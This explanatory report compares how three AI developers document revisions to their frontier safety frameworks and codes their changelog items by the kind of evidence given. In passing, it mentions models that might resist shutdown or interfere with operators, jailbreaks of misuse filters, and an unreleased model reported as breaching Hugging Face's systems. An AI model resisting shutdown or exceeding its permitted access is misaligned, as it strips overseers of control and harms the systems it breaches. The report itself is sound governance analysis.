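# How AI developers document changes to their frontier safety frameworks, and what evidence they cite

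## What safety frameworks are and what a record of revisions contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities would be dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. The frameworks cover frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, and catastrophic harms such as an engineered epidemic. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024.

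At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers agreed to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the Berkeley nonprofit that introduced the idea in 2023, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

No law required the first frameworks. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks for their own rules, as the research centre GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but Anthropic (2026) still described the RSP as voluntary when it announced version 3.0. A company can revise its own voluntary policy, and all three companies have done so.

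### A threshold and its safeguards

All three frameworks cover the danger that a model could help someone make biological weapons, and this example is enough to show how the parts of a framework fit together.

The developer begins with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm with an AI model, by what steps, and how severe the harm would be. In one threat model for biological weapons, roughly, someone with a science degree but no experience of weapons work asks an AI model for help, gets the know-how they lack, and then obtains and releases an agent that kills on a large scale.

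The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability in a model that triggers stronger safeguards or further review. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. Its "High" threshold in that area, as quoted by METR, is meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would give them. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0, a model reached the corresponding level if it gave actors with low to medium resources enough help to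 add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The fixed baselines in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind wordings matter because, if each new model were compared only with the last one on the market, the industry could reach a dangerous level of capability through many small increases without any single model crossing a threshold. Words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" are much less precise, and the developer has to decide when a model fits them.

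Developers rely largely on evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. According to METR, Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. It also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology tasks. Testers have to draw out a model's full ability, which the field calls elicitation, because careless prompting can make a capable model look harmless. For the same reason, OpenAI (2023) planned in the beta version of its framework to test models that it had trained specifically for the misuse in question and stripped of any protections.

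A safeguard is a measure that makes the harm less likely once a model has the ability. The main safeguards against biological weapons are misuse filters and protection of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that make it work. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) set out its plans for both. Classifiers, smaller models trained to spot dangerous content, would read the user's prompt and score the reply as the main model wrote it. Slower monitors would check the text afterwards, and a response team would patch any jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the protections. Vetted partners with a beneficial purpose could have looser settings.

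Filters can't stop someone who steals the weights and runs the model on their own machines. So Anthropic also planned to require several people to authorise access to the weights, make that access temporary, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

The frameworks also set when safeguards must be in place. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High threshold needs them before release, and one that reaches the next level, Critical, needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. Astra therefore required stronger safeguards. Had OpenAI worded the threshold differently,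 the same model might not have required them, so a small edit to a framework can have large effects.

### Why the companies revise their frameworks

None of the three companies presented its framework as finished. OpenAI called its beta a "living document" and described its estimates of the risk levels as speculative, pending further research. Anthropic also calls the RSP a "living document", and Google DeepMind writes that it will keep developing the FSF as it identifies new risks.

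New models are the most obvious cause of revision. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level and announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The same announcement covered a two-week pause in some training and a hold on OpenAI's largest planned run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

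Evaluations also provide less reassurance as models improve, and very little once a model nearly passes them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Companies also find out which of their own rules they can follow. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of the RSP, it found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model a question many times and keeping the best answer. In one area the tests did not establish the sixfold scaling buffer that the policy required as a safety margin, and Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with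 confidence. Anthropic's own assessment, which may be right, was that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic also attributes revisions to its experience of an industry in which the danger depends on what many developers do. A revision can therefore follow from a view about competitors as easily as from a test of a particular model.

Between September 2023 and July 2026 the three companies published fifteen versions, and therefore made twelve revisions.

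| Date | Anthropic: RSP | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: FSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | | |
| 18 December 2023 | | Beta | |
| 17 May 2024 | | | 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | | |
| 4 February 2025 | | | 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | | |
| 15 April 2025 | | 2 | |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | | |
| 22 September 2025 | | | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | | |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | | |
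| 17 April 2026 | | | 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | | |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | | |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | | |

Anthropic's dates show when each version took effect. OpenAI published no revisions during its sixteen-month gap; Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described the April 2025 changes as the first since the framework's debut. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 has no date yet, and the company's 1 September page on Astra still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own amendment rules, is not a version of the Preparedness Framework.

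The number of versions is a poor guide to how much a framework has changed. Anthropic describes one version of its framework as a comprehensive rewrite and another as a minor revision to a footnote.

### The change, the reason and the evidence

All three companies now keep some list of revisions inside the framework document. An entry can contain three separate things: the change to the text, the developer's reason for making it, and the evidence supporting that reason, such as a test result, an incident, a published paper or the advice of a named expert.

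A record can show every change without giving reasons or evidence. The clearest example is a redline, a copy of the document that marks every insertion and deletion but doesn't explain them. A record can also give reasons without evidence. OpenAI's beta framework gives a rationale for each risk level. For the High level on weapons, the rationale is partly that letting people with basic training create such threats would make them much more accessible. This is an argument, not a finding, and OpenAI did not claim otherwise.

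Suppose a developer tests each new model with 200 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. A model that answers at least 60% correctly crosses the biological threshold and must then have misuse filters and well-guarded weights. The change is that the next version of the framework raises the cutoff to 80%. The reason the developer gives is that models scoring between 60% and 80% offer novices no practical help, because the questions test recall and laboratory work depends on manual skill.

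In one version of the record, the developer cites a trial that a university laboratory published that spring. Sixty novices had the help of a model that had scored 72%, and sixty had only a search engine. Both groups attempted a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure, and they completed about the same number of steps. Because the developer cites the trial, anyone can look it up and question its methods. A reader might ask whether 120 people were enough to reveal a modest benefit, and whether the novices had any practice in getting good answers from the model. The model may also have refused some of their questions, in which case the result reflects how often it refused as much as what it knew. The reader may well conclude that the trial does not justify an 80% mark.

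Now suppose the entry reads, "We have found that scores below 80% do not translate into practical help." The developer claims to have evidence, but readers can't look it up. The evidence could be the same trial, a larger and better one, or a few staff members' impressions from an afternoon of testing. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can only decide how much to trust the company.

In the last version, the entry reads, "We have raised the mark to 80% to reflect the threat model better." This gives a vague reason for the change but neither cites nor asserts any evidence for it. An even less detailed entry would give only the new number.

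The evidence a developer cites can help an outsider tell whether a revision is a correction or a loosening. Suppose a model scoring 70% needed safeguards under the old version of a framework but does not under the new one. The revision is a correction if the developer discovered that the old threshold was wrong, and a loosening if it wanted to sell the model without the cost and friction of filters. The edit to the text is identical in both cases, and the stated reason may well be too. Readers cannot determine the motive even from good evidence, because a correction can also be convenient, but they can judge whether the new threshold is sound.

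Anthropic has acknowledged this temptation in relation to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. In the RSP, it undertakes to "strive to avoid" making those goals less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach them. The process for amending the RSP itself is largely internal. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that also oversees parts of the policy. Anthropic promises to publish the new version by the date it takes effect and to record the differences in the changelog, but it could keep that promise without giving reasons or evidence for the changes.

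A company may have had evidence for a change even if its entry cites none. Companies have several reasons to keep evidence private, some of them good. Anthropic lists legal duties, trade secrets, personal privacy and public safety as grounds for redacting the public versions of its Risk Reports, the periodic assessments that the RSP requires. Public safety is a strong reason when the evidence concerns biological weapons, because a full account of what a model got right about a pathogen could help someone make a weapon.

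Outsiders sometimes see the private material. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of its August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's conclusions thus differed somewhat from Anthropic's, and someone who read only the public report could hardly have made the same check.

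Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" from the published findings and that this made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that the details of what is speeding up Anthropic's research are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

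Anthropic has committed to say whenever it redacts something from its Risk Reports and to try to briefly explain why. Its rule on policy changes requires only the differences and includes no such commitment. A reader who finds no evidence beside a change in the changelog therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic withheld evidence or had none.

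## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind record their revisions

The three companies record the reasons for their revisions in different places. Anthropic has revised its framework eight times and has the longest record, spread across a changelog, a web page and parts of several other documents. OpenAI has published one revision, which it explains in three parts of the framework and in a separate post. Google DeepMind relied on blog posts until April 2026, when it began listing changes in the framework itself.

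### Anthropic's changelog

The changelog fills the last four of the 21 pages in Anthropic's policy. It has a dated entry for each of the nine versions, oldest first, and the entries vary widely in length.

The entry for version 2.0, from October 2024, is the longest. After a paragraph on the aims of the revision, Anthropic lists eleven changes, each under its own heading. The item on the testing schedule, for example, gives the old rule, the new rule and the reason, so a reader can follow the change without opening either version of the policy. Anthropic must now carry out a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in training efficiency, has grown fourfold, or after six months' worth of improvements made after training, up from three months. Anthropic explains that the shorter interval led teams to put frequent testing ahead of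 thorough testing and improving their methods.

Several of the other ten entries have the same parts, but some are much less structured. The last of the eleven, on accountability, covers four changes, including wider duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer and a public page for summaries of past reports. Anthropic gives no reason for any of the four.

Versions 2.1 and 2.2 have shorter entries with brief arguments. In its two-sentence entry for version 3.0, which replaced the whole policy, Anthropic calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to a post for the changes and the reasoning behind them.

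In that post, Anthropic said it would discuss only "some of the thinking". More of it appears in the policy's introduction, in a passage that remains in version 3.4. Under the previous version, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In an appendix, it adds that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. These are probably the most important explanations in the document, and a reader who read only the changelog would miss them.

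The next three entries are brief. In version 3.2, Anthropic authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of Risk Reports, let it approve the choice of reviewers, and formally required regular briefings for it. The entry is one sentence long and gives no reasons. In the entry for version 3.3, Anthropic writes that it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but it quotes neither the old wording nor the new, so a reader can't tell whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross without comparing the two texts. In the current policy, that threshold is a long paragraph with four footnotes.

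Version 3.4 has a fuller entry again, with five numbered changes and reasons for three of them:

- Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, after working through a case that the earlier wording had not settled.
- It must now share completely unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, where it previously had to share them with all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic explains that some information is sensitive enough to need tighter limits, especially as the company grows.
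- Each Risk Report now describes the company's models and activities as of a date up to 30 days before publication, which spares Anthropic from adding very recent developments at short notice.
- Anthropic must disclose publicly, at a high level, when it redacts something from a Risk Report. It gives no reason, but notes that its previous report already met this standard.
- Several external reviewers may each take a different part of a report, provided that at least one of them evaluates every part. This also comes without a reason.

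The unevenness causes the most trouble for a reader following a single threshold through the versions. In version 2.0, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, because such models could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. In version 2.1, it split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research work and one for dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. The two-sentence entry for version 3.0 has nothing on either level. In the entry for version 3.1, Anthropic refers to changes in how it puts the automated research threshold into practice, but the changelog doesn't include version 3.0's definition of that threshold.

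Anthropic's entry for version 3.4 explains a decision about the threshold meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems at a growing pace. Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, while overall progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

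### Anthropic's web page and redlines

Anthropic also keeps a web page of dated updates, which links to every earlier version of the policy. In April 2026 it promised to log all further changes both there and in the changelog. Some entries on the page are not about revisions, such as the decision on Claude Opus 4.6 and a March 2026 update to the company's separate policy on reporting noncompliance.

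Anthropic's web page and changelog don't always describe a revision the same way. Version 2.2 changed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects model weights and belongs to the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), its graded sets of safeguards. The standard already didn't have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On the web page, Anthropic calls this a minor revision to a footnote and refers readers to the changelog for details. In the changelog, it uses neither "minor" nor "footnote", but it argues for the change on the grounds that the biological and chemical threat comes from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

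The web page gives more detail on version 3.1. Anthropic quotes the ambiguous wording from version 3.0, which referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean that AI capabilities as a whole were advancing twice as fast, or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic meant the first. Doubling researchers' productivity is much easier to reach, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double the results. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives a numerical example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain.

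The two accounts of version 3.1 also differ on what changed, why, and how much it mattered. On the web page, Anthropic describes two minor updates, made after readers pointed out unclear language, and says neither significantly changed the substance. In the changelog, Anthropic lists three points, including one on how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. It attributes the new definition to "further discussion" and acknowledges "some substantive changes". Both accounts may be true, since the readers' comments could have started the discussion. But Anthropic links the revision to outside criticism only on the web page.

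The web page is less complete for the earlier versions. In its entry for version 2.1, Anthropic announces a commitment to reconsider its capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. It mentions only in the changelog that it dropped an older commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. For version 2.0, the page has no list of changes, only a review of Anthropic's first year under the policy, in which the company connects the longer testing interval to evaluations it finished three days late. The changelog gives the general reason for the longer interval, which the web page leaves out, but doesn't mention the late evaluations.

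Of the versions up to 3.3, Anthropic published redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, all small revisions. Redlines are most useful for small revisions, and one for version 3.0 would have marked nearly every line. The lack of a redline for version 2.1 is harder to explain, because Anthropic described those changes as minor too. Readers can still compare the old and new documents.

Two other documents contain parts of the record. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report. The section is organized by subject rather than version number, with headings for the two revised thresholds, the coverage dates, the redactions, and governance and review. This arrangement probably suits most readers better than the changelog does.

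The second document, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), archives Roadmap goals that Anthropic has completed or meaningfully modified. These goals can change without a new version of the RSP. One was to find jailbreaks in the company's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as its bug bounty participants, outsiders whom it rewards for finding them. The entry preserves the goal as Anthropic set it in February, the target date of 1 January 2027, and the dates Anthropic completed the goal (6 October 2026) and removed it (19 October). It also describes how Anthropic checked the result, by building an automated system to attack its own safeguards and comparing it with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September. The RSP's changelog does not set out the old text, the outcome and the supporting test side by side.

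### OpenAI's appendix and announcement

OpenAI had only one revision to explain and did so at some length. Near the beginning of version 2, it gives four reasons for updating the framework. It expected its models to become capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm soon, so safeguards would need more planning and coordination. It was releasing models more often and needed evaluations to keep pace. The growing number of frontier developers made it more important to share safety work. OpenAI and others also had another year of experience with safety frameworks. OpenAI gives these reasons for the revision as a whole and does not match them to individual changes.

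OpenAI gives more specific explanations in a box about the capability categories it tracks. It split up the beta version's Model Autonomy category. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards, because OpenAI saw a distinct risk of a rapid acceleration that would be hard to follow. Long-range autonomy, and a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown, became research categories, which OpenAI studies further before it sets thresholds. It considered their threat models too immature for full tracking.

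OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological capabilities a research category, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion from the framework, writing that many of the problems persuasion poses need society-wide solutions and that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

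The change log is Appendix A. OpenAI introduces its twelve numbered items as "key changes", so it doesn't claim the list is complete. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out on the same day and has six headings.

| Change in Appendix A | Treatment in the announcement |
|---|---|
| 1. Clarify how capabilities, risks and safeguards relate | No separate item |
| 2. Define the High and Critical thresholds by the risks behind them; remove the "low" and "medium" levels | Two thresholds described; removed levels not named |
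| 3. Set five criteria for the capabilities to track | Included |
| 4. Update the tracked categories; handle persuasion elsewhere; move nuclear and radiological capabilities to research | Included, but without stating that the nuclear category had moved |
| 5. Introduce research categories | Included |
| 6. Give more detail on elicitation; define automated "scalable evaluations" and expert "deep dives" | Evaluations included; elicitation left out |
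| 7. Provide safeguard guidelines for each risk | No separate item |
| 8. Establish Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports | Included, with the former name of the first, the Preparedness Scorecard |
| 9. Replace a "flawed approach" to checking whether safeguards work | New reports mentioned; old approach left out |
| 10. Give safety drills lower priority | Left out |
| 11. Clarify the focus on marginal risk, given other systems on the market | Included, with conditions for adjusting safeguards |
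| 12. Clarify the governance process | Covered briefly under other headings |

In the post, OpenAI describes the changes as "targeted improvements" and leaves out the items that sound least like improvements. It does not mention that it was giving safety drills lower priority, or that its reason for removing the "low" and "medium" levels was that they had played no operational part in its work. It also omits its admission that re-running capability tests on a model with safeguards in place was a flawed way to find out whether the safeguards worked. A short post has to leave something out, and anyone could find these items in the appendix.

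On marginal risk, though, the post is plainer than the appendix. In item 11 of the appendix, OpenAI refers to its "approach for maintaining responsible safeguards" if another developer releases a dangerous system, but doesn't mention that its own safeguards might change. In the post, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements in that case. It would first have to confirm that the landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework also requires OpenAI to share information to support the claim that its safeguards are more protective.

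In the post, OpenAI also gives a direct reason for the new automated evaluations. Advances in reasoning allowed it to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and testing had to keep up. In the appendix, OpenAI only defines the evaluations.

A reader following one category needs more than one of these texts. Appendix A and the post both explain how OpenAI will handle persuasion outside the framework, but only the box gives the reason for removing it. The name Model Autonomy appears in neither the appendix nor the post, so a reader who knew the category from the beta version would have to find the box to learn what happened to it. Neither the appendix nor the post includes a redline, and the framework does not link to the beta version.

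### Google DeepMind's posts and its short list

Google DeepMind announced versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework in separate blog posts. The most recent of these, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), presents version 3.0 under three headings.

Google DeepMind describes a new Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. The company says the level builds on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

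The second heading covers misaligned models, which might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down. Version 2.0 took an exploratory approach, with warning levels for when a model starts to think deceptively. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind added procedures for models that could speed up AI research to a potentially destabilising degree. It also widened the use of safety case reviews, which are detailed analyses of how the company has reduced a risk to a manageable level. For the most advanced research capabilities, they now cover large-scale internal use as well as external launches, because internal use can also pose a risk.

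Under the third heading, Flynn and colleagues describe a sharper risk assessment process, with more precise definitions of the critical levels. The post is readable and gives reasons for most of what it covers, but it does not list the edits individually.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the first to list changes in the document itself. Section 5.3 lists six for that version: Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; merged the exploratory misalignment domain into one that also covers AI research; raised the recommended security level for three kinds of misuse; added detail on how it manages risk; described its internal governance; and added a glossary. For versions 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0, the section gives only a date and a link to the old document, so readers have to consult the posts or compare the documents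 to find out what changed.

Google gives almost no reasons in the list. It comes closest in the security item, where it says the higher level is meant to protect against non-state actors and insider threats. Elsewhere in the framework, it explains that the new tracked levels capture significant but not severe risks that may appear at a lower level of capability. A reader starting from the list would have to search for this explanation.

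Google DeepMind announced version 3.1 by adding two short paragraphs to its September 2025 post and marking the page as updated on 17 April 2026. In the new passage, Flynn and colleagues explain that the tracked levels are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner, and they mention the extra detail on risk management. They leave out the other four items on the list. The glossary is a minor omission, but the higher security level is a substantive change, and the merged risk domain arguably is too. Because the post still has its original date at the top, someone reading the company's announcements in date order could easily miss the revision.

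Google may keep a much fuller internal account of its revisions. It commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The review covers both the framework and Google's adherence, and draws as necessary on evaluation results, research, information from industry forums and the company's record of following the framework. Corporate governance bodies then examine the assessment together with the new version. The section on updates does not commit Google to publishing the assessment.

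### The three records compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Changelog at the end of the policy; web page of dated updates | Opening section on reasons, box on categories, Appendix A | Section 5.3, since version 3.1 |
| Level of detail | From one sentence (3.2) to eleven headed changes (2.0) | Twelve numbered changes for version 2 | Six brief items for 3.1; only dates for earlier versions |
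| Reasons given | For many changes, within the entry; for 3.0, in a linked post and the policy's introduction | General reasons at the start, specific ones in the box and some items | Almost none in the list; some in the posts |
| Redline | For 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, among versions up to 3.3 | None in the framework or the post | None in the framework or the post on 3.0 and 3.1 |
| Links to old versions | Yes, on the web page | None in the framework | Yes, in section 5.3 |
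| Separate announcement | A post for 3.0; entries on the web page for smaller revisions | One post, April 2025 | Posts for 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0; 3.1 added to the post for 3.0 |

Anthropic's record is the most useful for research, mainly because it combines old versions, several redlines and reasons for many of the changes. It also takes the most work to use, since the fullest account of a given revision may be in the changelog, on the web page or in the policy's introduction. OpenAI's appendix is the best single list of changes for one revision, but OpenAI has used the format only once, so it's hard to know how well it will work for later revisions. Google DeepMind's list is quick to read and makes the old documents easy to find, but it doesn't explain why anything changed.

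The nine other companies in METR's survey face the same choices about how to record revisions. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the five criteria in version 2 of its own framework, but doesn't give the version number or date of Meta's. If Meta has since revised its framework, readers can check what OpenAI drew on only if the old version is still available. The records of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't show whether Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI keeps a version history.

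### Which versions are current

A document's change log can't show that a newer document has replaced it, so readers depend on the company's website and news reports. In early December 2026, the latest versions appeared to be Anthropic's 3.4, OpenAI's 2 and Google DeepMind's 3.1. Google DeepMind has published a new version every seven to nine months, so it may soon replace 3.1.

Anthropic may also revise its policy again soon. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes an amended filing for Anthropic's share sale. In the filing, the company wrote that it might soon cross its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI progress, although it had not found that any current model had done so. It was considering an update to the RSP that would preserve human control over frontier model development.

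OpenAI's rewrite is further along. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company explained the rewrite in August by saying its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first set in 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI said the breach was not the only reason.

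OpenAI has already strengthened monitoring during development, introduced alignment and security safeguards earlier, and applied tougher safeguards when scaling up post-training. The Next Web reported that the new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. None of these changes will appear in the framework's change log until OpenAI publishes the rewritten version.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had published no such update when it placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity, so version 2 still applied. Under version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The standard it set for Astra is in the post on the model, which has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, rather than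 in version 2.

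## How many stated changes come with evidence

The change logs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind list 44 changes, and the companies cite evidence for none of them. For seven, a company claims to have learned something from testing its models or running its policy, but gives nothing a reader could look up. The other 37 come with an argument, a practical reason, a remark about clarity or no explanation at all.

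These numbers depend on what counts as one change and what counts as a reason, and other sensible rules give different numbers. The count of zero for the logs is the most robust finding, because it stays the same however the items are divided.

### The counting rules

Each change that the company gives its own heading, number or bullet point counts as one item. An entry with none of these also counts as one item, so version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) counts once, although its one sentence contains three changes. Edits to style, terminology and formatting don't count, which excludes one of the three numbered points in version 3.3. First versions have no items to count, and neither do versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), because Google's log lists only their dates.

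Each item then gets one main reason from a list of eight.

| Reason | What the item has to contain | Example from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation result | What testing showed about a model | RSP 2.0: models under ASL-2 safeguards had not reached harmful thresholds |
| Incident or operating experience | Something that happened, or that the company found while running its policy | RSP 2.0: testing every three months got in the way of better testing |
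| Outside expert input | Advice or criticism from outside the company | None |
| Research or another body's document | A study, standard or policy that shaped the change | None |
| Threat reasoning without a source | An argument about how harm could or could not come about | RSP 2.2: theft by the few employees capable of it adds little risk |
| Clarity | The company "clarifies" something or makes it clear, with no other reason | OpenAI's item 12, on governance |
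| Operational convenience | The framework becomes easier, more flexible or more useful to run | RSP 3.4: reports need not include very recent developments |
| No reason | Only the change | FSF 3.1: a glossary |

The label "operational convenience" sounds harsher than it should. It covers Anthropic's introduction of Capability Reports and Safeguard Reports, which the company expected to give decision makers a more complete picture of the risk. That is a good reason to add a document, but it concerns how the company works rather than how great the danger is.

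When an item gives several reasons, only the best-supported one counts. If there is a tie, the one higher in the table counts. Both rules favour the companies, so a low score is harder to attribute to harsh coding.

A statement about a whole version doesn't count towards each of its items. OpenAI opens its appendix by writing that the updates reflect "what we've learned". If that counted, all twelve items would be recorded as claiming experience. A remark that refers back to a list does count towards each item in it. Anthropic lists three changes in its entry for version 3.1 and then calls them "mostly clarificatory in nature", so all three go under clarity.

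The last mark records whether support for the change is cited, asserted or absent. Support is cited if a reader can look it up, and asserted if the company claims to have found, tried or observed something but gives no way to check. A link counts as a citation only if the linked document bears on the reason for the change.

### Three entries, from easy to hard

The item on testing intervals in version 2.0 of the RSP is easy to classify. It counts as one item because it has its own heading. Anthropic introduces the reason with the words "We found that", so the reason counts as operating experience. The support counts as asserted because the entry doesn't include how many rounds of testing the company had done, which teams struggled or what work they put off.

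OpenAI's item 4 is harder to classify. It introduces a new list of tracked categories, removes persuasion, and demotes nuclear and radiological capabilities to a research category. The only reason in the item is the word "accordingly", which refers to the five criteria in item 3. Those criteria concern the kind of harm a capability could cause, so the item goes under threat reasoning, though this reads a lot into one word.

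Item 4 also has the only links in OpenAI's appendix. One leads to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, and the other to a February 2025 report on misuse of its products. Both documents show where OpenAI will continue its work on persuasion. Neither supports removing persuasion from the framework, so a count of links would wrongly record this change as backed by evidence.

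The hardest item is the change to security threat models in version 2.0 of the RSP. Anthropic clarified which attackers the ASL-3 Security Standard has to stop. It also dropped the lower ASL-2 standard's commitment to protect models against scaled attacks and distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy on a model's outputs. Anthropic gave a reason only for dropping the commitment, saying that models under ASL-2 safeguards had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds.

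This item could go in any of three categories. Its heading begins with "Clarified", which suggests clarity, and the argument that a weaker model is less worth copying is threat reasoning. But the claim that the models were below the thresholds depends on testing them, so under the rule that favours the companies the item goes under evaluation results, with asserted support. It is the only item in that category, and it is weak because Anthropic names no model or test. The claim is also close to circular, since a model stays under ASL-2 safeguards because Anthropic has judged that it doesn't need stronger ones.

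### The results

| Version | Items | Evaluation result | Experience | Expert input or research | Threat reasoning | Clarity | Convenience | No reason | Asserted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| RSP 2.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RSP 2.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RSP 3.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
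| RSP 3.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RSP 3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RSP 3.3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RSP 3.4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Anthropic** | **26** | **1** | **4** | **0** | **4** | **5** | **6** | **6** | **5** |
| **OpenAI, version 2** | **12** | **0** | **2** | **0** | **3** | **4** | **2** | **1** | **2** |
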